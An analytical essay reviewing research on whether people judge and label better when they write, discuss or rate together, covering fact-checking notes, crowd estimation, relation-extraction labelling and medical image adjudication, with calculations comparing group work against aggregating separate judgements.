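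Researchers could test whether raters reward a note's substance or its appearance by showing them two versions of the same note, one with padding and one without, or one with a relevant link and one with an irrelevant link. If the padded version scored higher, raters would be rewarding length itself. This test would also be worth running before training a reward model on such ratings, since models already learn wordiness from human preferences.

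### Forty minutes of work against seven

Suppose that the whole gain did come from the partner. It would still have to justify the extra work. A solo note took up to seven minutes of one person's time. For a joint note, including the time both partners first spent alone, the limit comes to:

$$2 \times 7 + 2 \times 13 = 40 \text{ person-minutes}$$

These are time limits, so some people will have finished sooner, and pairs whose texts didn't match needed longer. By these limits, a joint note took nearly six times as many person-minutes as a solo note. The discussion alone accounted for 26 person-minutes and raised the experts' rating by about half a point out of ten.

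A cheaper way to use two people is to have both write alone and keep the better note. The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$ and correlation $r$, the gap has an average size of $2s\sqrt{(1-r)/\pi}$, so the expected advantage of the better note is

$$E[\text{better score}] - \text{mean} = s\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{\pi}}$$

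The experts' ratings of solo notes had a mean of 2.9 and a standard deviation of 2.0. The correlation is unknown. It would be zero if one partner's score revealed nothing about the other's, but it is probably positive, because both wrote about the same post and some posts are easier to write about than others. The formula gives these estimates:

| Who rated the notes | Average solo note | Joint note | Better of two, *r* = 0.5 | Better of two, *r* = 0 |
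|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Democrats | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Republicans | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 5.4 |

On these figures, every group would rate the better of two partners' solo notes higher, on average, than a joint note. In the experts' ratings, the average joint note would do as well only if the correlation between partners' scores were above 0.8.

This estimate is rough. A bell curve with the experts' mean and standard deviation would put about 7% of notes below zero, though the scale runs from 0 to 10. Some of the spread in scores also comes from raters' personal tastes, so the higher-rated note is partly higher by luck. That matters most for the partisan ratings, where about five people from each party judged each note. In the other direction, the number of observations in the researchers' test suggests that they averaged each pair's two solo notes before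 computing the standard deviation. Single notes would then vary more than the table assumes, and the better one would score higher.

The calculation also assumes that somebody always recognises the better note. A real selector makes mistakes, but could match the average joint note in the experts' ratings by picking the better solo note about 70% of the time if the scores are uncorrelated, or about 79% if the correlation is 0.5. Those percentages assume that errors are equally likely for large and small gaps. In practice people mostly confuse notes of similar quality, where a mistake makes little difference to the rating.

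Joint writing looks better when partners can't see each other's party. Those pairs gained 0.76 points, which would raise an average solo note from 2.9 to about 3.7. The better of two solo notes would score the same if their scores correlate at 0.5. A joint note can also include what both people noticed, while choosing one solo note discards the other person's contribution. But two solo notes take only 14 person-minutes, plus the time to choose between them.

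The comparison is even less favorable to teams if the full 40 minutes go to solo work. Five people could each write a note in a total of 35 person-minutes, leaving five minutes to choose the best one. By the same reasoning, the best note would score about 4.5 if the correlation is 0.5, and about 5.2 if it is zero. Five minutes is probably too short to choose perfectly among five notes, but even a far from perfect choice could score above 3.7.

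### The cost of coordination

The time limits don't account for the difficulty of getting two people to work at once. Mohammadi and Yasseri point out that contributors with different views would have to be available at the same time, which could lengthen delays on Community Notes, where published notes already take 26 hours on average to appear. Their alternative, having one person revise after AI feedback, takes up to 17 minutes of human work plus the wait for that feedback.

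Pairs can also be slower when both people are already in the room. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri, 2020) tested this with 195 people and photographs from motion-triggered cameras in a national park in Mozambique. For each photograph, participants recorded whether an animal was present, its species, how many animals there were, their behaviour and whether there were young. This task is closer to labelling AI outputs than note-writing is, because people chose from fixed options. The researchers could check the answers against labels combined from at least 25 earlier volunteers.

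Everyone first practised alone for 30 minutes. Half practised on antelopes, which are hard to tell apart and which everyone would later classify, and half mainly on other animals. Then 49 people worked alone for 45 minutes while the rest worked in 73 pairs of strangers. Partners shared a screen and had to agree on every answer. The researchers compared each pair's speed with the combined starting speed of its two members, to account for the pair using two people's time.

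Pairs generally did not improve more than people working alone. All groups became faster during the test, but by the last third, people working alone had sped up significantly more than comparable pairs. Accuracy did not differ consistently on four of the five questions. On species, the hardest question, pairs with one antelope-trained partner improved more than people without that training, whether those people worked alone (*p* = 0.036) or with each other (*p* = 0.018).

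Pairs of trained people had no such advantage. Their accuracy on species improved by 24% on average, compared with 40% for trained people working alone. Pairs with one trained and one untrained person improved by 29%, which was not significantly different from the improvement for trained people working alone. So untrained people benefited from a trained partner, but there is no sign that the trained partner benefited. A manager with one trained person would have little reason to add an untrained one, except perhaps to teach the untrained person.

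Straub and colleagues conclude that the drawbacks of coordinating consistently outweighed the benefits of having a partner. The evidence is less consistent for correct species labels per minute. Untrained people working alone clearly outperformed untrained pairs, but the differences between trained people working alone and pairs that included a trained person could be due to chance. Pairs in this experiment also had to agree on one answer from a list, so if one partner already knew the species, the other had nothing to add. Two people writing a note can each contribute a fact, which could make up for some of the time they spend talking.

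## When does a group judge better than its members do separately?

A group can be more accurate than its members for two reasons. Combining separate judgements cancels some of their errors, even if the people never meet. Talking can also change the judgements themselves, as when one partner in the wildlife experiment recognised an antelope that the other didn't. A developer can get the first benefit with simple arithmetic on separate ratings, so a team is useful only if discussion improves on that result.

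### Averages and votes

Suppose three raters estimate how many factual errors a long response contains. The true number is 10, and their estimates are 7, 10 and 16. The average estimate is 11, so its squared error is 1. The raters' own squared errors are 9, 0 and 36, which average 15. The variance of their estimates (the average squared distance from 11) is 14. The squared error of the average estimate equals the raters' average squared error minus this variance, 15 − 14 = 1.

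This holds for any set of estimates. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the estimates, $\bar{x}$ is their average and $t$ is the truth, then

$$(\bar{x}-t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-t)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) use this identity, called the diversity prediction theorem, in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. Variance can't be negative, so by this measure the group average is never worse than the typical member. It can still be worse than the best member, and here the second rater had the exact answer.

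If the three raters talk first and settle on 11, the variance drops to zero, but the group's answer is no closer to the truth than the average of their separate estimates. If the third rater persuades the others that there are 16 errors, the variance also drops to zero, but the squared error rises to 36. Discussion improves the group's answer only if it moves the average towards the truth, for instance because the second rater can point to the ten errors.

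Preference labels are choices rather than numbers, so the relevant result for them is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If $n$ people (an odd number) vote independently between two options, and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

As the group grows, this probability approaches 1 if $p$ is above one half and 0 if $p$ is below one half. A large group whose members are each slightly more likely to be wrong than right is therefore almost certainly wrong.

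The theorem depends on independence. Suppose each rater picks the better response 60% of the time. In one case, their errors are independent. In the other, the worse response is so convincing in a fifth of the comparisons that each rater has only a 20% chance of being right, while the chance is 70% in the rest. Individual accuracy is 60% in both cases, but large majorities do much worse in the second:

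| Number of raters | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, some comparisons mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% |
| 5 | 68% | 68% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |

With three to five raters, the number careful datasets use, shared errors of this size make almost no difference. In the second case, adding raters can never raise accuracy much above 80%, because the extra raters get the same comparisons wrong. Stronger shared errors would matter even with three to five raters, and if all the raters always made the same choice, the majority's accuracy would stay at 60% however many there were.

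Discussion could also help most in those misleading comparisons. At least one of three raters chooses correctly in 49% of them, but the majority does so in only 10%. If the rater who is right can give the others a convincing reason, discussion could close some of that gap.

### How far aggregation alone can go

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) asked 1,128 Americans to judge the accuracy of 20 news articles each. The articles came from a set of 207 that Facebook's systems had picked out, often because they looked false or were spreading widely. Half the participants saw only the headline and opening lines, and the other half also saw the publisher's web domain. Participants did not discuss the articles with each other. Three professional fact-checkers separately researched all 207 articles.

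The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. Among participants who saw the publisher, the average rating of eight people correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, and the average rating of 22 people correlated with it at 0.66. The researchers conclude that a small, politically balanced crowd can match the professionals.

That comparison is slightly generous to the crowd, because an average of three fact-checkers is a steadier target than a single one. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with each of the three as well as they agreed with each other, the correlation between the fourth's ratings and their average would be

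$$\frac{0.62}{\sqrt{(1+2\times 0.62)/3}} \approx 0.72$$

So 22 laypeople came close to matching one professional. That is a good result for people who spent about 36 seconds on each article, and ten such ratings cost roughly $0.90. The crowd did worse where the professionals disagreed. When all three fact-checkers gave the same verdict, 26 laypeople rated a randomly chosen true article above an untrue one at least 90% of the time, compared with 74–78% when the fact-checkers were divided.

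### Seeing other people's answers

Lorenz and colleagues tested a very limited form of interaction. They put 144 students at ETH Zurich into groups of 12 and had them answer each of six questions about Swiss geography and crime five times. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or no new information, depending on the question. They could not talk, and they earned money for each estimate close to the truth.

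Some guesses were enormous, so the researchers worked with logarithms. The average guess for the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006 was 838, more than four times the true figure of 198. The geometric mean, which comes from averaging the logarithms, was 174. A developer's method of combining numerical ratings can therefore matter as much as the choice of raters.

When students could see other people's estimates, the variance within groups fell sharply, but the error of the group average barely changed. By the identity above, the members' own estimates must have become more accurate on average, so the paper's title is somewhat misleading about the harm.

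The group's reliability became harder to judge. The students' estimates clustered more closely, often around a wrong value, so the truth lay nearer the edge of their range or outside it. The students also became more confident.

Joshua Becker and colleagues published a similar experiment in 2019 with a more encouraging result. They asked 1,120 Democrats and Republicans factual questions on which the parties tend to differ, such as how unemployment had changed under President Obama. Participants saw the average answer from others in their own party and could revise their estimates twice. According to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019), individual beliefs became 35% more accurate, and the two parties' answers moved closer together even though neither party saw the other's answers.

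Individuals can become more accurate merely by moving towards the average, so the change in the group's average is more informative. Chuang, Suresh and colleagues (2023) calculated this change for the human groups in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, where they also repeated the experiment with language models playing partisans. Over the three rounds, the error of the groups' averages fell by about 33% of the true value. If the true value were 100, for example, an average that started at 160 would fall to about 127. Chuang and colleagues explain that people whose first estimates are more accurate tend to revise less, which pulls the others towards the truth.

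It isn't clear why the Swiss groups did not improve in the same way. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of exchanging answers depends on the combination of how spread out people's first estimates are and how much a few people influence everyone else. Exchanging answers can therefore help on one question and do nothing on another, and a developer would rarely know in advance which to expect.

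### Exchanging reasons

People who talk can explain their answers. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) was partly a reply to the Swiss experiment. Students at the University of Pennsylvania estimated 16 quantities, such as the population of London, twice. Some worked alone throughout, while others discussed each question for 90 seconds in an online chat with seven to nine people before their second estimate. Those who talked improved on 12 of the 16 questions, while those who worked alone did not improve significantly on any.

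These results also concern individual accuracy, so they conflict less with the Swiss findings than they seem to. In Gürçay and colleagues' model, people shift their estimates partway towards the median of the group's first estimates, and less confident people shift further. A developer can calculate that median without a discussion.

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) provides stronger evidence that talking helps. At a public event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people answered eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each question. They then formed groups of five, which had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone could revise all eight answers alone. The comparison of group and individual answers uses the 280 groups with complete data.

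The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. The four groups needed about 27 person-minutes per question, including the time their members first spent alone, compared with nearly eight person-hours for the 1,400 people answering alone.

But the answers of one or two groups were no better than the average of their own members' first answers. The advantage appeared only when the researchers averaged at least three. A simple formula helps to explain this. If answers miss the truth by $b$ on average (their bias) and vary around that value with variance $v$, the expected squared error of the average of $m$ independent answers is

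$$b^2 + \frac{v}{m}$$

Averaging more individuals' answers reduces the error from variation but not the error from bias, even in a huge crowd. The groups' answers were less biased than the averages of their members' answers, although the evidence for this was modest ($p$ = 0.03). Averaging the answers of several groups then removed much of the remaining variation.

This works only if the groups don't influence each other. Discussion made answers within a group more alike but pushed different groups' answers further apart. Averaging revised answers from people in different groups gave an error 26% lower than averaging answers from people who had talked to each other. A developer who can afford 20 raters per item should therefore prefer four separate conversations to one large one.

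Navajas and colleagues also checked whether the groups had simply applied a formula to their members' first answers. They tested seven rules, including taking the median, weighting by confidence and adopting the most confident person's answer. The groups' answers were more accurate than those from any of the seven rules. In a laboratory repetition with 100 students, participants rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" highest of six descriptions of how they had reached agreement.

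Here too, a second attempt without discussion achieved almost nothing, reducing the crowd's error by less than 3% on the four questions that nobody discussed. This doesn't show that the pairs who wrote fact-checking notes gained little from a second attempt, because the tasks are too different. Someone who has no idea how tall the Eiffel Tower is can't do much with more time, whereas a writer can look up a source or cut a confusing sentence.

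The result for single groups matters more for joint writing, because a pair's note or critique is one group's answer, and a developer can't average it with other pairs' texts to remove its peculiarities. The developer could still collect critiques from several pairs, but that would multiply the cost.

### Confidence in pairs

Two people who disagree cannot settle the matter by majority vote, so they need another way to decide whom to believe. Bahrami and colleagues (2010) studied this in *Optimally interacting minds* with a task in which one person often sees better than the other. Each participant watched two very brief displays of six striped patches and decided which display contained a patch with stronger contrast. According to *Joint perceptual decision-making*, a later discussion of the experiment, partners whose answers differed talked for as long as they liked and then gave a joint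 answer.

Partners with nearly equal eyesight for this task did better together than the better one did alone. When their abilities were very different, the pair did worse than its better member. The researchers explain both results by assuming that partners tell each other how confident they are and follow whoever is more confident. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ measure how sensitive each partner is to small differences in contrast, the model predicts a sensitivity for the pair of

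$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Two equally good partners would be about 41% more sensitive together than alone. If the weaker partner is only 40% as sensitive as the stronger, the pair does slightly worse than the stronger partner alone, and at 20% it does 15% worse. This happens because people judge their confidence by their own standards, so a poor observer can feel as sure as a good one, and the pair goes with the poor observer's answer too often.

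Raters who know different amounts about a subject would face the same problem. If a programmer and a novice compare two pieces of code, the novice's confidence may deserve very little weight. The wildlife experiment loosely fits this pattern, since trained people showed no sign of gaining from an untrained partner.

Equal partners may not need to talk to get this benefit. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) created virtual pairs from people who had answered separately, and took the more confident member's answer. These pairs also outperformed their better member. A developer could copy the method by asking raters for a confidence score with each label.

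The method fails on questions that most people get wrong. Koriat found that confidence in an answer reflects how many people share it more than whether it is correct, so on these questions, choosing the more confident answer gave worse results than relying on the better individual. For example, many people would confidently approve a response that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. Someone who knows that it is Canberra could explain the mistake in a conversation, but their confidence score alone may not outweigh the others' scores.

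### Facts that only one person knows

Psychologists study this kind of situation in hidden-profile experiments, a design that Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in the 1980s. They give each member of a group some facts that everyone gets and a few that no one else has. The shared facts favour one option, but all the facts together favour another. No member can find the better option alone, so the members have to pool what they know.

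Suppose three raters compare two summaries of a town's parking rules. All three notice that summary B has a clearer layout and a friendlier tone. Only summary A gives the correct starting date, the correct fee and the exemption for residents, but each rater notices a different one of these advantages. Each rater therefore counts two points for B and one for A, and votes for B. Adding more voters with the same partial knowledge would only make the result look more certain. If the raters pooled what they had noticed, they would count three points for A and two for B.

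In such experiments, groups often discuss the facts that everyone already has and overlook the ones that only one member knows. Gürçay and colleagues list this excessive focus on common information among the known causes of bad group decisions. Chance alone would produce some of it. If each of three people mentions any fact they know with a probability of 40%, a fact that all three know comes up with a probability of

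$$1-(1-0.4)^3 \approx 78\%$$

while a fact that only one of them knows comes up 40% of the time. The members also start out in agreement on the wrong option, which gives them little reason to keep looking.

People can also pool such facts without talking. Someone who reads several separately written critiques, as the editors in *HelpSteer3* did, can find points that only one critic noticed. If a team does talk, its members could write alone first, like the pairs in the note-writing experiment, because people may be less likely to forget a point they have already written down.

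### Do politically mixed groups judge better?

People with opposing politics may know different facts, and they may make different errors, which would cancel out in an average. In Allen and colleagues' study, Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers considerably more than Republicans did, but a crowd of 26 Democrats did not agree with them significantly more than a balanced crowd of the same size ($p$ = 0.35). Including both parties reduced accuracy little and made the result easier to defend against charges of bias. However, the balanced crowd did not beat the all-Democratic crowd, and none of its accuracy came from discussion between Democrats and Republicans.

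Wikipedia editors do have to work together. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) examined more than 200,000 Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) by how much the editor had written in articles about American liberalism and American conservatism. They used the variance of these scores to measure how polarised an article's editors were. A machine-learning model graded the articles in six steps, from brief "stubs" to "featured articles".

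More polarised teams had better articles in all three areas, even after the researchers accounted for article length, number of edits, number of editors and their experience. For political articles, a one-unit rise in variance multiplied the odds of a higher grade by 18.57. This number sounds enormous, but a variance of one is the largest possible and would require half the editors at each extreme. The variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04. A rise of that size multiplies the odds by

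$$18.57^{0.04} \approx 1.12$$

The odds of a higher grade are then about 12% greater for political articles and, by the same calculation, about 3% greater for articles on social issues and science.

Even this modest advantage may not come from the mix of views. Nobody assigned editors to articles at random, and a good article may attract contributors from both sides. The political scores were also rough. Their correlation with party was 0.35 among 28 American editors who answered a survey and identified with or leaned towards a party.

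The editors' discussions suggest how a mixed team could improve a text. Shi and colleagues found that polarised teams had longer debates, with fewer hostile outbursts and a narrower range of topics. They also cited Wikipedia's policies more often, including its rule that articles take a neutral point of view. Opponents who cannot persuade each other can still appeal to a rule they both accept, so any benefit of a mixed team may depend on having such rules.

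## Does discussion improve the labels people give?

Labelling tasks often come with written rules too, and a rater who knows the rules can correct someone who doesn't. Researchers have mostly tested this with relation extraction, in which a rater decides whether a sentence expresses a relation, such as a person having lived in a place. Under the official rules for that relation, a national official counts as having lived in the country, but a city official doesn't count as having lived in the city. Raters must also ignore anything they know from outside the sentence. The rules determine the right label for most sentences, so researchers can check raters' answers.

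### One counter-argument

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) had raters argue without meeting. Each rater labelled a sentence, explained the label in writing, then read an earlier rater's argument for the opposite label and could change their label. Earlier raters had found these sentences especially hard. The 51 people who only labelled them were right 59% of the time, and the 116 who went through all three steps were right 71% of the time.

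More than half of that gain appeared before anyone had read an opposing argument. People who had to explain their labels were already right 66% of the time on their first answers. Writing down a reason may have made them think harder, but the researchers couldn't rule out that less careful people had abandoned the longer task. Reading opposing arguments added only about five points.

In an early version, bad arguments also moved almost as many people away from a right answer as good arguments moved towards one. When the researchers wrote the counter-arguments themselves, people changed their labels 46% of the time, compared with 20% when other raters wrote them. But the share of changes that led to the right answer did not differ significantly. The researchers got better results by selecting people whose own explanations used longer words and sentences. These people were right 63% of the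 time at first and 78% after reading a counter-argument.

Drapeau and colleagues then compared methods at equal cost. Their full system, including this selection, reached 84% accuracy, compared with 58% for a majority vote and 64% for a statistical method that gives reliable raters more weight. Votes beyond the first three or four hardly helped, because most people made the same mistake on these sentences. However, the researchers selected raters only for their own system, so some of its lead comes from better raters rather than from argument.

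### Arguing back and forth

A written counter-argument can't respond to a reader's particular mistake, so Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018), in *Cicero*, put raters into live conversations. They first taught the raters the labelling rules through a quiz with feedback, and gave five rules short names that were quick to cite in a chat. They also trained the raters to argue. After labelling a practice sentence, each rater picked the best of several justifications and learned what was wrong with the others, such as citing no rule or reading too much into the sentence. Only raters who then answered every test question correctly could continue.

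Next, everyone labelled all the sentences alone and gave reasons. The system then paired people who had labelled the same sentence differently in a chat that showed both of their reasons. They could argue for as long as they liked, and either could end the chat. Each then kept or changed their own label, so they didn't have to agree. The system never paired the same two people on the same sentence twice, and the process ended once every pair who still disagreed about a sentence had already discussed it.

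The researchers tested live discussion with 38 people, in batches of 9, 16 and 13, and had another 12 people use a copy of MicroTalk, which gives each person a single counter-argument. Individual accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points with live discussion and by 6.8 points with a single counter-argument (*p* = 0.014). The groups were small, but their accuracy before any argument was similar.

The choice of sentences weakens this result. Chen and colleagues used three other sentences plus the 20 from MicroTalk, for which Drapeau and colleagues had chosen only sentences that expressed the relation. "Yes" was therefore the right answer to at least 20 of the 23. A rater arguing for "yes" can often cite a rule, such as the one about national officials, while a rater arguing for "no" has to show that no rule applies. If that makes "yes" easier to defend, discussion would raise accuracy on these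 sentences but could lower it on others. A test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" sentences would show whether it does.

Chen and colleagues' second task avoided this problem because each question had seven to ten possible answers. They based it on the board game Codenames, in which players look for a word that fits some clues but not others. One practice question asked people which of "business", "card" and "knot" was related to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed". The answer was "card", since a business can be a corporation and a knot is a unit of speed.

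Accuracy on this task rose from 66.7% to 98.8%, or from 56 to 83 correct answers out of 84, with twelve people answering seven questions each. Someone who has overlooked the second meaning of "knot" can see the mistake as soon as a partner points it out. The researchers had also checked in advance that each question had one best answer that could be defended against all the others, whereas few judgements of AI responses are that clear-cut.

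The result also reflects several discussions per person, about six on average. In the transcripts, some participants repeat an argument they had heard from an earlier partner, so a good argument could spread through the whole group of twelve. Participants also earned a bonus for holding the right answer at the end of a discussion. No comparison group revised its answers alone, so it's unclear how much people would have improved just by thinking again.

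### Training and cost

Chen and colleagues added the training after pilot runs in which many discussions failed because one or both people didn't understand the rules. They gave the discussion group and the MicroTalk group the same entry test, so the test doesn't explain the difference between them. But they never ran the final system with untrained people, so it's unknown how much the training itself contributed.

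Discussion didn't clearly make people better at working alone afterwards. On four further relation sentences, people who had taken part in discussions were right 73.9% of the time, compared with 69.3% after single counter-arguments and 66.7% with no argument. These differences could easily be due to chance. A developer would probably have to pay for discussion of each difficult item rather than use it once to train raters.

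A live discussion took each worker an average of 225 seconds and paid 50 cents, while reading and answering a counter-argument took 14 seconds and paid 5 cents. Workers spent much of the extra time waiting for their partner to reply, so letting people answer whenever they are free might cost less. Chen and colleagues recommend discussion for the hardest tasks, such as building test sets. For ordinary training data, they suggest that more but noisier labels may be better value.

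### Disagreements that discussion can't settle

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) provides the missing comparison between people who discuss their labels and people who only reconsider them. In the main condition, 316 people labelled texts alone, then joined groups of three in which exactly one person disagreed with the other two. They discussed the text in two rounds about an hour apart, and each person then gave a final label privately. Another 26 people saw how others had labelled the text but couldn't talk to them, and 24 only revised their own labels.

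People who had talked labelled relation sentences with known answers significantly more accurately than before, and more accurately than either comparison group. Neither looking again nor knowing that others disagreed had a detectable effect. This is good evidence that exchanging reasons can improve labels, although the comparison groups were small. The researchers also left out any label that someone had changed to "irresolvable", an option offered so that nobody had to pretend to agree. If people chose it mostly for difficult sentences, their scores would have risen partly because those sentences no longer counted.

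The second task was to decide whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic. The researchers chose 40 reviews on which five earlier raters had split three to two, and there was no official definition of sarcasm to settle the disagreements. Before talking, 43% of people expected disagreement because a review contained conflicting signs. For the relation sentences, 18% expected disagreement for this reason, and the most common expected reason was missing context, at 49%.

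Groups were less likely to agree when their members thought a case was subjective, the category was vaguely defined or the evidence conflicted. But sarcasm cases as a whole weren't significantly harder to resolve than relation cases. The reason for a disagreement therefore seems to predict better than the type of task whether discussion will resolve it. Raters could give that reason with their labels, and a developer could have them discuss only the cases they are likely to resolve.

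Groups whose members wrote similar amounts were less likely to agree, and when they did agree on a relation sentence, they were less likely to be right. Perhaps one person with a decisive argument often did most of the writing, while everyone kept writing when the group was deadlocked. The experiment didn't vary how much people wrote, so getting some members to write less would not necessarily improve a group.

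Schaekermann and colleagues also looked for signs that people were giving in to the majority. About half of the groups that began with a two-to-one split ended with everybody choosing the majority's label, which the researchers take as evidence that their method discourages such conformity. That conclusion is too strong, because the other half includes groups that never agreed as well as groups that the dissenter won over, and the proportions don't show whether the person who was right prevailed.

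Keeping groups together was also difficult. Only 78% of participants finished all four stages, and the researchers dropped 110 of 418 groups because too few people remained or those who remained already agreed.

### Fewer disagreements without a right answer

Researchers often measure disagreement between raters when there is no answer key. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) separates this disagreement from ambiguity, which it defines as a single rater's uncertainty about an item. Raters mark a range on a scale instead of one point. A wide range means the rater would accept many scores, while two narrow ranges far apart mean both raters are sure but disagree.

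The average width of the ranges measures ambiguity. The measure of disagreement depends on how much the ranges overlap, but wide ranges overlap more often by chance. On a scale of length 1, the researchers therefore calculate rater $i$'s agreement with rater $j$ as

$$\text{agreement}_{i,j} = \frac{\text{length of overlap}}{\text{width of } i\text{'s range}} - \text{width of } j\text{'s range}$$

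The second term is roughly the overlap expected if $j$ had placed the range at random. Suppose one rater marks 0.2 to 0.4 and another marks 0.3 to 0.5. Half of the first range overlaps with the second, and the overlap expected by chance is 0.2, so the agreement is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the second rater had marked 0.6 to 0.8, the agreement would be −0.2. The item's disagreement score is the sum of each rater's agreement with the others, averaged over raters, with the sign reversed.

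Chen and Zhang tested two remedies on 50 word pairs, scored for similarity, and 50 online comments, scored for toxicity. They addressed ambiguity by adding context, such as the comment to which someone was replying. They addressed disagreement by having separate groups of two or three people discuss an item and write a guideline that would prevent similar disputes. Raters who had taken no part in the discussions then scored all the items with these guidelines. This is efficient because a guideline from one discussion can inform thousands of later labels.

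Among the 10% of items with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word similarity and 11.2% for toxicity. These figures cover only five items per task, each rated by five people. Items with high disagreement also tend to show less when they are rated again, even if nothing has changed. However, when new raters scored the same items with added context, disagreement did not fall significantly, which makes it less likely that remeasurement explains the whole reduction.

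Across all 50 items, the guidelines had no significant effect, and average disagreement rose slightly in both tasks. On the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines also made individual raters less certain, perhaps by pointing out considerations they would otherwise have missed. The researchers tested the guidelines on items that groups had discussed, so it is uncertain whether they would help with new ones.

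The fall in disagreement also doesn't mean that the scores became more accurate. One group decided that opposites such as "light" and "dark" count as similar. Raters who follow that rule will agree more, but they would agree just as well if the rule were that opposites count as dissimilar. The choice matters to a developer because a model trained on the scores would learn whichever rule the group preferred.

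Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) argue in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* that disagreement between raters can reveal an unclear item rather than a careless rater. In their illustration, ten people describe a sound in their own words. Five write "animal" and three write "dog barking", but a majority vote keeps only "animal" and loses the more specific description. Across four labelling tasks, recording how many people chose each answer produced better data than taking a majority vote. A discussion that pushes everyone towards one label could lose the same information.

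### A language model as the partner

Much of the effort of discussion goes into bringing people together, so in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) replaced the human partner with a language model. They instructed Claude 3 Haiku, a small model far weaker than current ones, to question raters Socratically, asking for evidence and probing gaps in their reasoning, but to leave the decision to them. Each of 133 participants labelled one review for sarcasm and one relation sentence, discussed both with the model and could then change their labels.

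Accuracy on the relation sentences with known answers rose from 53.5% before discussion to 64.8% after it, or from 38 to 46 correct labels out of 71. "Not expressed" was the correct answer for 45 of the 71, so someone who gave that answer every time would have done almost as well as the participants did after discussion.

This matters because the model's most harmful mistake pushed people towards "not expressed". The model sometimes told them that a sentence had to state the relation explicitly, although the rules also allow clear implications. Participants switched 24% of all relation labels, and about three quarters of these changes were from "expressed" to "not expressed". Either better reasoning or a general shift towards "not expressed" would have raised the score. The answer key is also puzzling, since the sentences come from Drapeau and colleagues' collection, and every sentence in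 the MicroTalk test did express the relation.

Khadar and colleagues report that their model outperformed human discussion, but they compared it with Schaekermann and colleagues' older data instead of randomly assigning people to discuss their labels with a human or a model. In their analysis of those data, accuracy rose only from 47.2% to 48.9%, but they included labels on which people had disagreed too little to need a discussion, which would dilute any effect of discussion. Their own experiment also had no group of people who revised their labels alone.

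Participants were very sure of 58% of their labels before talking to the model and 85% afterwards, though they changed only 6% of their sarcasm labels. The model usually ended by approving a participant's reasoning. Some participants noticed that it accepted weak arguments, and one called it "an echo chamber". A developer who gives confident labels more weight would then be treating the model's approval as evidence that a label is correct.

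### Do discussed labels produce better models?

All these experiments measured only the labels. Evidence about trained models comes mainly from medicine. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues developed a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists separately graded photographs of eyes on a five-step scale from no disease to the most severe form. They then discussed every image they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus, a process doctors call adjudication.

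In the test set, the consensus identified 210 images with moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of the specialists' separate grades would have caught 185 of these, or 88.1%, and placed ten milder cases in the same group. The consensus served as the answer key, so these numbers can't prove that it was right. But the reasons for the corrections suggest that many were valid. A specialist reviewed the images on which a separate group of eye doctors had voted differently from the consensus. The most common cause of disagreement, at 36%, was a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that the doctors had missed. Another 20% involved marks from dust or the lens that could look like disease.

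The discussion also revealed that some specialists, when checking for a related condition, had counted signs of disease in a wider area of the retina than the standard protocol specified. This inconsistency, which a majority vote would have hidden, could then be corrected in the affected grades.

The consensus labels made up only 0.22% of the images used to develop the classifier, and the classifier did not learn from them directly. It learned from about 1.7 million images that nobody had adjudicated. The researchers used the 3,737 adjudicated images to choose between designs and settings, such as the resolution of the photographs. They measured performance by the area under the curve, which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Here "diseased" means moderate or worse:

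| Answer key | Original model | With higher resolution | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Specialists' consensus after discussion | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The last set of changes improved the classifier by only 0.008 when measured against the majority-vote labels, but by 0.026 when measured against the consensus labels. Better labels can therefore help a developer see which changes are worth making, even if there are far too few labels to train on.

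The table doesn't isolate the effect of discussion on the final model, because the researchers also added training images and changed the model's architecture. They never tuned an otherwise identical classifier on majority votes. Krause and colleagues leave the effect of training on consensus labels to future work. Their results support using discussion more narrowly, in line with Chen and colleagues' advice to reserve it for the labels that developers use to test and compare models.

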